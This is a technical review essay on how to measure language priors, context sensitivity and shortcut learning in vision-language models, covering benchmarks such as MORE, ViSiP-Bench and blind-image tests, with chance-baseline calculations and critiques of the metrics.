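If the Boeing came with its own options, many flips were unavoidable. The correct answer, the name of the object and the misleading option would all be new. Only the language option could carry over, because it depends on the question, which is the same for both photographs. Assuming that it did carry over, a model could repeat its answer in only one way:

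```
image TCE = 1 − share of pairs on which the model picks the language option both times
```

A random guesser picks the language option both times on one pair in 16, so its TCE would be 0.94, compared with 0.75 when the options stay the same. A model that picks the language option half the time, independently for each photograph, has a strong language prior, but its TCE would still be 0.75, which would look like good sensitivity.

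New options would also distort the comparison between TCE and DCE. Another photograph of the same Dornier doesn't require new options, so a random guesser's context DCE would still be 0.75. Its TCE would be 19 points higher, which a reader could mistake for evidence that the guesser used the pictures.

The question TCE has the same problem. Changing the question almost always requires new options, because a city can't answer a question about a founder. The only option likely to remain is the name of the object. A high question TCE therefore shows mainly that the model doesn't keep naming the object, and a random guesser would again reach 0.94.

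### High effects and low accuracy

Rewording the question caused more instability than any other change that kept the correct answer the same. Chen and colleagues present the effects in a bar chart without exact values. Each bar is based on 100 samples, so two bars near the middle of the scale could differ by almost 14 points by chance alone.

A language prior that depends on particular phrases would produce this instability. But MORE's questions pack several relations into one sentence, and a small slip in rewording can change the meaning. If "parent organization" became "manufacturer", the correct answer for the Dornier would no longer be Stuttgart, and a model that changed its answer would be right to do so. Guessing also produces flips under every kind of change, and the accuracies suggest that the models guessed a lot:

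| Model | Accuracy on MORE, final version |
|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 17.5% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 22.3% |
| Random choice | 25% |

With 1,000 test questions, the margin of error is about 2.3 points for GPT-4V and 2.6 for Gemini Pro Vision. The two GPT models are clearly below chance but too close to each other to rank, and Gemini's result is borderline. The questions involve only 251 entities, so a model that fails to recognise one will miss about four questions on average, which makes the true margin somewhat wider.

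These accuracies are too low to support the most natural reading of a high TCE, that the models' answers changed when the correct answer did, and changed to match it. A model can't be right on both images of a pair more often than it is right on one of them. If GPT-4V did as well on the pairs as on the test, it was right on both images in at most 16.5% of answer-changing pairs. If its TCE was 0.8, it would have changed its answer on 80 of every 100 pairs, and at least 63 of those 80 would have included a wrong answer.

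If the options stayed the same and the answers flipped more often than they did when the same query was repeated, the image must still have had some influence. A model that picks Toulouse for the Dornier and Manzell for the Boeing has responded to the change of image without inferring the right answer from either one. So a high TCE is evidence that a model does not always follow its language prior, but not that it reasons correctly about the image.

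### How much the wrong options explain

The models chose the language or the vision option more than 40% of the time, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of bias towards one source of information. But random guessing among the four options would select one of these two 50% of the time. If the share was 45% and the accuracy 17%, the remaining 38% of answers would have gone to the misleading option or been unreadable. If nearly all answers were readable and the 45% was split fairly evenly between the language and vision options, the misleading option would have been the most common choice. A model that picks Manzell may well have recognised the Dornier and then made a mistake about the parent company, which is an error of reasoning rather than perception.

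The language and vision shares need to be read separately, because a combined share below 50% can still hide a strong language prior. The vision option, the Palace of Justice, is obviously not a body of water, so a model that understands the question can easily dismiss it. If 35% of choices fell on the language option and 10% on the vision option, the combined share would be only 45%, but the language option would be well above its random share of 25%.

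The language option also depends on which model made the guess, and GPT-4V's choices shifted when another model supplied the guesses. This makes sense, since a model is most likely to choose a wrong guess that it would have made itself. The share of answers on this option therefore partly measures how similar two models' priors are, and a model with an equally strong prior for a different city would seem less biased.

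The first version of the study contains better evidence about the effect of the options, because Chen and colleagues also asked the questions without any. Suppose a model picks the correct option whenever it can produce the answer unaided, and otherwise guesses at random. If *a* is its open-ended accuracy, its multiple-choice accuracy should be *a* + 0.25 × (1 − *a*). The actual scores were all lower:

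| Model | Open-ended | Expected with four neutral options | Actual with MORE's options | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 15.6% | 36.7% | 24.4% | 12.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 12.2% | 34.2% | 28.9% | 5.3 |
| LLaVA | 7.4% | 30.6% | 17.5% | 13.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 6.1% | 29.6% | 11.9% | 17.7 |
| BLIP-2 | 2.7% | 27.0% | 15.9% | 11.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.3% | 26.7% | 16.6% | 10.1 |

On this estimate, the design of the options lowered the models' scores by 5 to 18 points, enough to explain why most scored below chance. It doesn't explain their poor scores in general, since even the best model answered fewer than one question in six correctly without options. Most of the difficulty lies in identifying the entity and recalling the facts about it.

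The shortfalls are only approximate. A small model such as BLIP-2 may reply with something that matches none of the options, which lowers its score even though no option misled it. But scoring free text can also miss correct answers. The Dornier record lists several accepted answers, including "Stoccarda", the Italian name for Stuttgart, but no such list is complete. If the open-ended scores understate what the models know, the true shortfalls are larger.

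Longer chains of reasoning hurt some models much more than others. With answer options, Gemini Pro fell from 33.5% on two-step questions to 24.4% on three-step ones, while GPT-4V fell only from 25.6% to 23.2%. GPT-4V's open-ended scores were almost identical, at 15.8% and 15.3%. Each extra step adds a chance of error, so one would expect a larger drop. GPT-4V may have failed mostly at the first step, recognising the object, so that the number of later steps hardly mattered. Three-step questions may also have answers that are easier to guess.

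GPT-4V scored about 8 points higher in the first version than in the final one, and Gemini scored about 7 points higher, which put it above chance. The companies may have updated the models between versions, or the options or the prompt may have changed. Whatever the reason, the gap is large enough that a "below chance" score reflects the particular test set-up as much as the models.

### Trying to reduce the biases

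The first version proposed a procedure called Decompose-Verify-Answer (DeVA) for models that outsiders can't retrain, and further training for open models. The final version proposed CAVE, an agent framework in which the model works through a series of steps instead of answering at once. The steps are meant to make it combine information from the image and the question.

| Model | Alone | With CAVE |
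|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.5% | 30.5% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 22.3% | 33.2% |

Gains of 13 and 11 points are well beyond the margin of error. But a model that ruled out the name of the object and guessed among the other three options would score 33.3%, slightly more than either model reached. A model that also ruled out the language option would score 50%. CAVE could therefore have raised accuracy by making the models better at ruling out implausible options, without making them better at interpreting the pictures.

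Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations at this level, but the two effects could help if someone measured them with CAVE running. A model that reads more pictures correctly should change its answer less often when the same Dornier appears in another photograph. A model that makes a new random guess among three options for each photograph would change its answer on two thirds of the pairs.

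### Later measurements

No study seems to have repeated the two estimates, as Chen and colleagues defined them, on models from 2025 or 2026, so the results on MORE describe models that are long out of date. Several newer studies measure how often answers change when images change, and some of their measures are similar to Chen and colleagues' estimates. Zhu and colleagues, for example, compared edits that change the answer with edits that don't, but they edited pictures, while Chen and colleagues swapped whole photographs.

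Exchanging whole images is common in tests of medical models. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses questions about whether an X-ray shows a particular finding, and replaces the X-ray with one that has either the opposite label or the same label. It defines two rates, both limited to questions that the model first answered correctly:

```
opposite-label flip rate    = share of correct answers that change
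                              when the new X-ray has the opposite label
unrelated-image answer rate = share of correct answers that stay the same
                              when the new X-ray has the same label
```

The opposite-label flip rate is more informative than an ordinary TCE because it includes only questions the model answered correctly on the original X-ray. Since the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", a model that was right the first time and changes its answer when the label changes must be right again. If the model answers every question, multiplying the flip rate by its accuracy on the original X-rays gives its paired accuracy. For example, a model with 80% accuracy and a 60% flip rate is right on both X-rays in 48% of pairs.

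One minus the unrelated-image answer rate is similar to the DCE in Chen and colleagues' first version, which held only the correct answer fixed. An X-ray of another patient changes the ribs, the heart and the position of the finding together. Chen and colleagues would call a stable answer robust, whereas the name of this rate raises the suspicion that any X-ray would have produced the same answer. Both readings are possible because a model can also give stable answers, and so reach a DCE of zero, by ignoring the image.

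The same work comes closer to separating the core entity from its context by masking part of the X-ray. It measures the share of correct "yes" answers that change when the mask hides the finding, and how stable the answers are when the mask hides something irrelevant. It also identifies 1,976 questions whose correct answer depends on the X-ray, which excludes questions that a model could properly answer from the text.

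*ModaLens* (2026) gives the model a written report along with the image and the question, then replaces only the image with one from another study. It compares how often the answer flips when the swap changes the label and when it doesn't. The difference was never distinguishable from zero, even with other ways of classifying uncertain findings. By the same reasoning as for a model with several habits, this suggests that the models rarely used the image to work out the answer and that most flips had other causes.

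This is less damning than it sounds, because the report stays the same when the image changes. A model that relies on the report can reasonably keep its answer even if the new image contradicts it, and a doctor might do the same. *ModaLens* also describes its flip rate as sensitivity to the change of image, not as proof that the model looked at the finding in question.

*From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026) avoids the uncertainty about options in MORE. It keeps the question and options fixed, replaces the image, and counts how often the medical model's choice changes. But it still treats the original answer as correct, whatever the new image shows. Its "image sensitivity" therefore mixes swaps that should change the answer with swaps that shouldn't, much as the literal formula for the total effect does.

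It also splits the flips by their effect on accuracy. The visual-benefit rate is the share of questions that a model gets right with the original image and wrong with the replacement, and the visual-harm rate is the reverse. Reporting the two rates separately keeps gains and losses from cancelling out, as they nearly did in CNN+LSTM's accuracy after objects were removed.

Other recent work uses causal terms for different quantities. *Who Drives the Probability Game of VLMs?* (2026) measures changes in the probability of the answer, token by token, and tests the effect of the image with an empty question. This test captures what the image alone prompts the model to write, so a model that simply names what it sees could show a large effect. Xu and colleagues define an "average causal effect" of misleading associations and a "direct causal strength" for the model's reliance on what is visible.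 The terms "direct causal strength" and DCE are easy to confuse, but a high direct causal strength is desirable, while a high DCE is a fault.

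## What the two effects cannot show about shortcut learning

A high context DCE or a low image TCE may result from a shortcut the model learned in training, but other faults can produce the same values. A model can also have ideal values for both effects and still depend entirely on a shortcut.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned the positions. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels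 (the moons were smaller) all fit the training pictures, so no test on pictures of the same kind can tell these rules apart.

### When the cue moves with the entity

Cows usually stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Imagine a model that has to decide whether a photograph shows a cow or a camel, with these accuracies:

| | Pasture | Desert |
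|---|---|---|
| Cow | 95% | 60% |
| Camel | 60% | 95% |

Ordinary photographs mostly show cows on pastures and camels in deserts, so an experimenter who builds pairs from them will sample almost only the 95% cells. An answer-changing pair then consists of a cow on a pasture and a camel in a desert. An answer-preserving pair consists of, say, two photographs of one cow on different pastures. With two answer options and independent errors, the effects are:

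```
TCE = 0.95² + 0.05²   = 0.905
DCE = 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095
```

The model appears to work well, and adding a few unusual photographs hardly changes this. If 5% of the photographs show an unusual pairing and the experimenter draws photographs at random, the DCE rises only to about 0.126, and overall accuracy is still 93%.

On ordinary photographs, a model that used only the background would seem even better, with a TCE of 1, a DCE of 0 and a paired accuracy of 100% on both kinds of pair. Paired accuracy on answer-preserving pairs would reveal this shortcut only if the two backgrounds suggested different answers, and here both suggest a cow.

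The solution is to test all four combinations of entity and context in equal numbers. Accuracy is then 35 points lower on the unusual pairings than on the usual ones. Moving a cow from a pasture to a desert changes the model's answer on 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 41% of pairs.

Interpreting that 41% requires all four cells. Suppose a second model scores 95% for both animals in pastures and 60% for both in deserts, perhaps because glare makes the animals hard to see. Moving the cow to the desert also flips 41% of this model's answers. But the desert lowers its accuracy on camels just as much, so the model does not associate deserts with camels. Its average accuracy is 77.5% on both the usual and the unusual pairings.

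*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested multimodal models on pictures with and without an object, and with and without something that often accompanies it, in all four combinations. When a hydrant was present, Llama-3.2 recognised it in 96% of street scenes but in only 83% of pictures from unusual places, such as a warehouse. The model also reported a hydrant seven times as often in street scenes without one as in random pictures without one. Hydrants being harder to see in warehouses could explain the first difference but not the second, so the street itself probably makes the model more likely to answer "yes", although bollards and post boxes may account for some of the false reports.

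The drop can be larger. GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects in COCO photographs with the accompanying cue and 67.6% in photographs without it. However, for each object Hosseini and colleagues filtered 32 candidate cues and kept the one with the largest gap, so these figures describe the most harmful cues they found, not typical ones.

### Flips that come from failed recognition

A high DCE doesn't show which cue caused it, because a second photograph of The Shard differs from the first in more than scenery, and the model may not recognise the tower in it. Benchmarks of misleading visual cues have the same problem.

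*MM-SpuBench* (2024) has 2,400 multiple-choice questions on nine types of cue, including backgrounds, accompanying objects, lighting, camera angle and unusual colours, such as a green banana. It uses images that CLIP, a model that matches images with texts, had misclassified while still ranking the right label among the more probable labels. GPT-4V then suggested which features might have caused these errors and wrote the questions.

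The score is plain accuracy. GPT-4V came first with 80.9%, perhaps partly because it had written the questions. It scored 83.6% on questions about backgrounds and 67.6% on questions about relative size. But the questions have no matching images without the cue, so a wrong answer may mean either that the cue misled the model or that the object was hard to recognise. The second explanation is more likely than usual because CLIP had performed poorly on all the chosen images.

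In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did make matching images (this is a different Yang from the one in *Compared to What?*). They started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o suggested which errors came from misleading cues, and people checked its suggestions, which left 194 questions. For each question, an image generator produced ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. For a question about the weather, both sets would show sunshine, but only one would include an open umbrella. They kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models was at least 30 points more accurate without the cue.

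With only ten pictures per set, a model that is right half the time whether or not the cue is present will still show a gap of 30 points or more by chance in 13% of comparisons. If three such models err independently, at least one will show the gap about a third of the time. Nearly two thirds of the 194 questions passed, so chance doesn't explain all of them, but some of the 124 cues may be harmless.

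On the original photographs, all 15 models scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, and the best scored 37.9%. OpenAI's o3 scored 29.0% on the originals, 50.0% on the generated pictures with the cue, and 85.5% on questions drawn at random from the same sources. Yang and colleagues attribute the models' difficulties to the cues, but a strong model had failed all the original questions, so they would probably be harder than random questions even without a misleading cue. The generated pictures without the cue are a fairer comparison.

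Two additions to a DCE test would help separate shortcuts from failed recognition. Researchers could ask the model to name the entity in each photograph and report the DCE separately for pairs where it names the entity correctly. They could also offer more than two answers and record which one the model switches to. If the model switches from "cow" to "camel" when the cow is in a desert, the desert is a plausible cause, whereas a switch to "horse" more likely means the model failed to recognize the animal.

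### When the answer should stay the same

Counting every flip as a fault assumes that the changed feature should not matter. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, examine when this assumption is right. They call a predictor counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing that feature, and whatever depends on it, never changes the prediction. A VQA model that is invariant to the context has a context DCE of zero.

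One of their examples is a model that reads a product review and predicts whether readers will vote it helpful. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction. Suppose positive reviews get more votes only because books attract both more positive reviews and readers who vote more often. The model should then ignore the tone. But enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which really are more helpful.

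Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor does not use information of this second kind, even if it would be useful everywhere. If the association is purely spurious, as with the books, and some further conditions hold, the best invariant predictor also has the best worst-case performance when the strength of the association changes.

They add that it is not obvious how to extend their results to question answering. In VQA, scenery can be useful evidence about an entity, like the red bus beside The Shard, even though it doesn't change the facts about that entity. A DCE of zero is therefore harder to justify than it may seem. Suppose the outline of a distant animal could be that of a cow or a camel, and 98% of such animals on pastures are cows. "Cow" is then the best answer on a pasture, but "camel" may be the best answer for the same outline in a desert.

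*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) makes a similar distinction using two well-known image datasets. It treats water in the background as a reasonable clue that a bird is a water bird, but does not treat gender as a reasonable clue that a person's hair is blond. The models' written reasoning often cited the bird's surroundings but never cited gender. Asking a model what it relied on is therefore not a reliable way to identify a cue.

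A context DCE of zero is a fair standard when the entity is clear in both images. The experimenter can check this by masking the surroundings and asking people the question. If people can't answer it from the entity alone, a change in the model's answer on that pair is weak evidence of a fault.

### Repeated answers and missing knowledge

A low TCE can also have a cause other than shortcut learning. Suppose a model answers "United Kingdom" for both The Shard and the Eiffel Tower. It may have recognised the Eiffel Tower and given its usual answer anyway. Or it may not have recognised the tower, or not have known where it stands, and guessed the most likely country because it had no better information.

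Separate questions can tell these cases apart. "What is this building called?", asked with the picture, tests perception. "In which country is the Eiffel Tower?", asked without the picture, tests knowledge. Suppose a model repeats its answer on 40 of 100 answer-changing pairs, which is a TCE of 0.6, and then answers both questions for every building:

| Names both buildings | Knows both countries | Pairs | Likely reason for the repeated answer |
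|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 20 | Failed recognition |
| Yes | No | 7 | A missing fact |
| No | No | 5 | Either or both |
| Yes | Yes | 8 | The prior prevailed, or the model failed to combine what it knew |

The prior may have supplied the answer in all 40 cases, but there is evidence only in the last 8 that the model had what it needed to do better. Better image recognition would help with the 20 pairs in the first row but might not help with the 8 in the last.

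The sorting is only approximate. A model may recognise a building's style well enough to guess the country without being able to name the building, and asking for the name may change how it processes the picture. The last row also includes reasoning errors, in which the model fails to connect two facts. In MORE, where the answer is two or three steps from the entity, there should be a question for each step.

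Knowledge can also hide poor perception. *Chimera* (2025) compares recognition questions about diagrams, where background knowledge helps little, with other questions about diagrams. A model that does much better on the other questions may be recalling facts instead of reading the diagram. Such a model could answer correctly for both images of an answer-preserving pair and look perfectly robust.

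### Cues that nobody tested

A low DCE applies only to the changes the experimenter tried. A model that keeps its answer when The Shard appears at night, in snow and from across the river may still rely on a flag that flies in every photograph. Adding more pairs of the same kind reduces the margin of error but doesn't test whether the model relies on the flag.

Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had appeared to be using the walls' colours, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly, but this apparent skill disappeared once the experimenters controlled for the smell. Neural networks can likewise use patterns in an image that are almost invisible to people, so a list of plausible cues will always be incomplete.

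Automatic searches make the list longer. Hosseini and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest things that often appear with an object, then used a detector to find photographs with and without them. But they had to exclude features the detector couldn't find reliably, such as sunlight, and GPT-4 is unlikely to suggest a cue that nobody has written about. Yang and colleagues started from a model's errors, which can lead to less obvious cues but misses any that produced right answers. *SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for associations in vision-language models without first choosing a classification task.

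Cues can also combine, and a test that changes only the light or only the background could miss a model's weakness to such combinations. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared 194 models, including CLIP and related models. Larger models tended to perform better overall (a correlation of 0.68), but size had almost no correlation (0.05) with robustness to biases that involved several attributes.

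### Evidence about training

Shortcut learning is a claim about how training led a model to behave as it does. The two effects describe only the finished model's behavior, so they cannot show that it learned a shortcut, even when the cue is well isolated. For example, Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more susceptible to misleading associations because their training sets are larger. However, they compared finished models that differ in many other ways, and did not test the idea by training models on more or less data.

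Some shortcuts do not come from frequencies in the training data. *TopoPerception* (2025) distinguishes statistical shortcuts, which exploit things that often occur together, from semantic ones, which follow from the meaning of the input. When asked what the man in the raincoat is holding over his head, a model can infer "umbrella" without having seen many similar questions. A low TCE on such questions is therefore not evidence that the model memorised which answers are common.

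The best evidence for shortcut learning comes from planting a cue in the training data. For example, in a yes/no task, an experimenter could put a small blue square in the corner of training pictures so that it agrees with the correct answer 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of the time. The experimenter would then train otherwise identical models on each version and test them on pictures where the square appears equally often with each correct answer. If adding or removing the square flips more answers in models trained at higher agreement rates, and has no such effect at 50%, the training data caused the models to rely on the square.

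Veitch and colleagues added a cue to product reviews by altering common words, for example changing "the" to "thexxxxx". In training, the cue agreed with the review's score only 30% of the time, so a model could improve its predictions by treating the cue as evidence against the score it indicated. They then switched the cue in each test review and measured how often the prediction changed. This rate fell to 1.4% with a training penalty suited to the causal structure of the data, but only to 2.8% with a mismatched penalty, strong versions of which also reduced accuracy.

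Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, planted a visual cue in the training of robot models built on vision-language models. These models produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. In training, each of two tasks had its own camera viewpoint, and the difference between the viewpoints was small, medium or large. At test time, the robot received the instruction for one task with the viewpoint of the other. Gerigk and colleagues counted a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the bowl for the task that matched the viewpoint, so they recorded the direction of the change in behaviour as well as whether it changed.

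They tested seven models at each of the three differences. SmolVLA, one of the smaller models, showed no shortcut behaviour at any of them. Replacing its vision-language component while keeping the same robot data generally increased shortcut behaviour, most of all when the replacement was PaliGemma. Whether a misleading cue in the training data leads to a shortcut therefore depends partly on the model. General ability was a poor predictor of shortcut behaviour. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average benchmark results of the components, but the robot model built with it had a high shortcut rate.

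Yang and colleagues provide figures for a model that answers questions. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on different mixes of ordinary questions and generated pictures with misleading cues, then tested it on cues that were not in the training set:

| Further training | Accuracy on originals with misleading cues | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions only | 34.4% | 79.8% |
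| Both kinds in equal parts | 64.8% | 74.5% |
| Misleading cues only | 78.4% | 67.2% |

The test sets contained only about 25 originals each, but Yang and colleagues averaged over five splits, and the differences are large. Extra training alone did almost nothing, so the change must come from the pictures with misleading cues. Yang and colleagues suggest that these pictures taught the model to pay attention to the whole scene. But the tempting answer was wrong in all of them, so the model could also have learned to avoid tempting answers. That would be a new shortcut, and it would explain the losses on ordinary questions. Testing the model on pictures in which the cue points to the right answer would help to decide between these explanations, since a model that avoids tempting answers should do badly on them.

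Looking inside a model can help show which rule it learned. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on written lists of up to eight coloured shapes, each with a label, and asked it for the label of, for example, the red one. Its accuracy was 100% on lists of that length but only 37.2% on longer ones. By transplanting internal values between matched inputs, they found that it was looking up shapes by their position in the list. They then trained it on pictures of the shapes, where it could not use list position, and later on a mix of pictures and text. Its accuracy on long written lists rose to 69.5%, and it now matched shapes by their content. Inserting meaningless filler between the items, which exposed the text-only model to more positions, raised accuracy only to 57.5%. The rule also varied with the random starting values, so such experiments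 need several training runs.

The order of training also matters. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) added textures to pictures used to train image classifiers. When the textures reliably predicted the correct label early in training, the classifiers performed poorly once the textures conflicted with it. Making the textures less reliable reduced the problem, but later training on data rich in shortcuts could undo the benefit.

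Finished commercial models go through several stages of training on data that outsiders can't inspect. Anyone can plant a cue while training an open model further, but this shows only which shortcuts the model is prone to pick up from new data, not how it acquired the ones it already uses.

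## Checking the result against other measures of language priors

A language prior could explain a low image TCE, but the TCE doesn't show which answer the model would favor given only the question, or how strongly. Other tests measure this more directly, and the simplest is to give the model the question without the image.

### Withholding the image

If a model answers "United Kingdom" to "Which country is this building in?" without a picture, it can only be using the question, the options and what it already knows. An experimenter can count how many of these blind answers are correct, or compare them with the model's answers when it has the image.

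Blind accuracy on popular tests is high. *MMGist* (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, questions without the images. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images.

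Some of the accuracy a model keeps without the images is luck. If a model scores 70% on yes/no questions with the images, random guessing would keep 71% of that accuracy. Luck inflates counts that combine several models even more. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models was right without the image on 2,190 of 4,751 questions, or 46%. Five random guessers, counted the same way, would reach 97% on yes/no questions and 76% on questions with four options, so the count means little for those formats. The count may also be too low in places, because GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions asked without the image.

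Blind accuracy reflects how guessable the questions are more than how much the model relies on its language prior. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right without the images and 80 with them. It may rely on its prior for 60 questions and use the image only for the other 20, or it may use the image for all 80, even though the question alone would often have been enough. Its TCE would be low in the first case and high in the second. Low blind accuracy doesn't guarantee a high TCE either, since a model that always answers "France" would have low blind accuracy and a low TCE.

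Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a test about chest X-rays. On unseen questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. So the questions contain strong cues to the answers, but this doesn't prove that the other models used them.

To make benchmarks fairer, Asadi and colleagues delete every question that any of the compared models gets right without the image. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with up to five options per question, this left 240 of 1,042 questions:

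| Model | Without images | With images | With images, remaining questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

If three models had guessed at random among five options, at least one would have been right on about half of the questions (1 − 0.8³ = 49%), so the filter may have deleted many sound questions. The remaining questions are especially hard for a model with a strong prior, because every model's blind answer to them was wrong and a model that repeats its blind answer scores zero. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing, although with 240 questions the shortfall could be due to chance.

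Some newer tests are much harder to answer without the visual material. On the 522 tasks of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the visual material and 6.6% without it. In three attempts without it, the model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four every time, which suggests lucky guesses.

### Why a missing image is an unusual input

A blind run doesn't measure the prior cleanly, because removing the image also changes other aspects of the model's behaviour. A question about an absent picture is an unusual input, and models vary in how they respond to it. When Asadi and colleagues asked leading models 200 such questions, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average.

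Estimates of what a model can answer from the question alone also depend on the wording of the prompt. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions with the image silently left out, and again with a note that the image was missing and an instruction to guess. On all three benchmarks they compared, accuracy was lower with the note. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five.

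A multimodal model without an image also behaves differently from the language model inside it. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) gave the same written exam questions to LLaVA and to Vicuna, the language model LLaVA is built on, and LLaVA did worse. The gap may not be entirely due to the missing image, because later training with images may have changed LLaVA's language component.

A black picture is not a neutral substitute, because it is still a picture, and "black" might be the correct answer to a question about colour. In *Treble Counterfactual VLMs*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) use the difference between a model's internal responses to a black picture and to no picture as a measurement. The TCE avoids the problem with black pictures because both of its inputs are ordinary photographs that fit the question.

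### Counterfactual VQA

Niu and colleagues gave the language prior its own part of the model, which processes only the question. Another part processes only the image, and a third combines the two. Each part scores every possible answer, and a formula merges the scores into one, written Z below. The letters *q* and *v* stand for the question and the image, and *k* for the knowledge the model gets by combining them. An asterisk marks an input the model doesn't receive.

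```
total effect           TE  = Z(q, v, k)   − Z(q*, v*, k*)
natural direct effect  NDE = Z(q, v*, k*) − Z(q*, v*, k*)
total indirect effect  TIE = TE − NDE = Z(q, v, k) − Z(q, v*, k*)
```

The total effect compares having both the question and the image with having neither. The natural direct effect adds only the question, so it expresses the language prior as a score. The model then gives the answer with the highest total indirect effect. For a picture of a green banana, the scores might look like this, with a score of 0 for both answers when the model has no input:

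| Answer | TE | NDE | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Green | 4 | 1 | 3 |

An ordinary model would answer "yellow", which has the higher total score. Most of that score comes from the question, so subtracting the prior changes the answer to "green".

This natural direct effect is easy to confuse with the DCE of visual context. The natural direct effect measures how the question affects the answer when the image is withheld, and a large value means a strong prior. A model that answers "France" for every building has a large natural direct effect but a context DCE of zero. Li and colleagues use "natural direct effect" differently. In their formulas, changing the image also changes the combined information, so they measure what Niu and colleagues would call a total effect.

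On VQA-CP v2, where answer frequencies differ between training and test, the method raised the accuracy of the S-MRL model from 38.46% to 55.05% and that of the UpDn model from 39.74% to 53.55%. Much of the gain came from training with the separate parts. When Niu and colleagues trained S-MRL this way but used only the combined part at test time, it scored 48.27%, so the subtraction added about 7 points.

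The gain was also very uneven. S-MRL's accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42.85% to 90.61%, but on questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers it rose only from 43.20% to 45.61%. On held-out questions with the training set's answer frequencies, the improved model got 66.24% of yes/no questions right. Much of the gain probably came from avoiding common training answers, which are usually wrong on the first test. A model that had mainly become better at reading pictures should not have done so much better on that test than on the held-out questions.

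The results depended heavily on how Niu and colleagues represented a missing input. They assumed that a part of the model that receives no input gives every answer the same score. When they used the answer frequencies of the training data instead, S-MRL scored 38.06%, no better than without the method. Most current models have no separate part for the question, so an evaluator would have to estimate the natural direct effect by running the model without the image.

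### Pictures that contradict the prior

Another approach is to show the model a picture for which the expected answer is wrong. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, built ViSiP-Bench from 4,500 pictures of rare but possible scenes, such as a square watermelon. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to an arithmetic problem, and the question asks what he wrote. Most of the models they tested answered 114, the correct solution.

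Earlier benchmarks assumed that all models expect the same answers. Ma and colleagues found that models agreed on the expected answer in less than 80% of cases. One small model, for example, expected dolphins to be pink. They therefore ask each model every question without the picture first, and treat its blind answer as its prior. Every question has four options. Two of their measures use only the questions on which the blind answer is wrong:

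```
prior adherence rate = share on which the model repeats its blind answer
                       when it has the picture
filtered accuracy    = share on which the model answers correctly
                       when it has the picture
```

The third measure, visual information gain, is the change in the log-odds of the correct answer when the model gets the picture:

```
gain = ln( p_V / (1 − p_V) ) − ln( p_B / (1 − p_B) )
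```

Here *p_V* is the probability of the correct answer with the picture and *p_B* is its probability without it. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) If the picture raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.60, the gain is 0.41 + 2.94 = 3.35. A negative gain means the picture made the correct answer less likely.

Ma and colleagues tested 24 models, including these:

| Model | Prior adherence | Filtered accuracy | Another wrong answer | Average gain |
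|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 69.9% | 4% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.6% | 68.0% | 3% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4% | 65.9% | 4% | – |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.0% | 63.0% | 7% | 10.1 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 51.5% | 42.9% | 6% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.7% | 51.3% | 6% | 10.6 |

When GPT-5.5 was wrong, it repeated its blind answer about 87% of the time. Errors spread evenly over the three wrong options would have matched the blind answer only about a third of the time. This is strong evidence that expectations shape the errors, but as with a low TCE, some of the repeated answers may occur because the model failed to recognize what was in the image.

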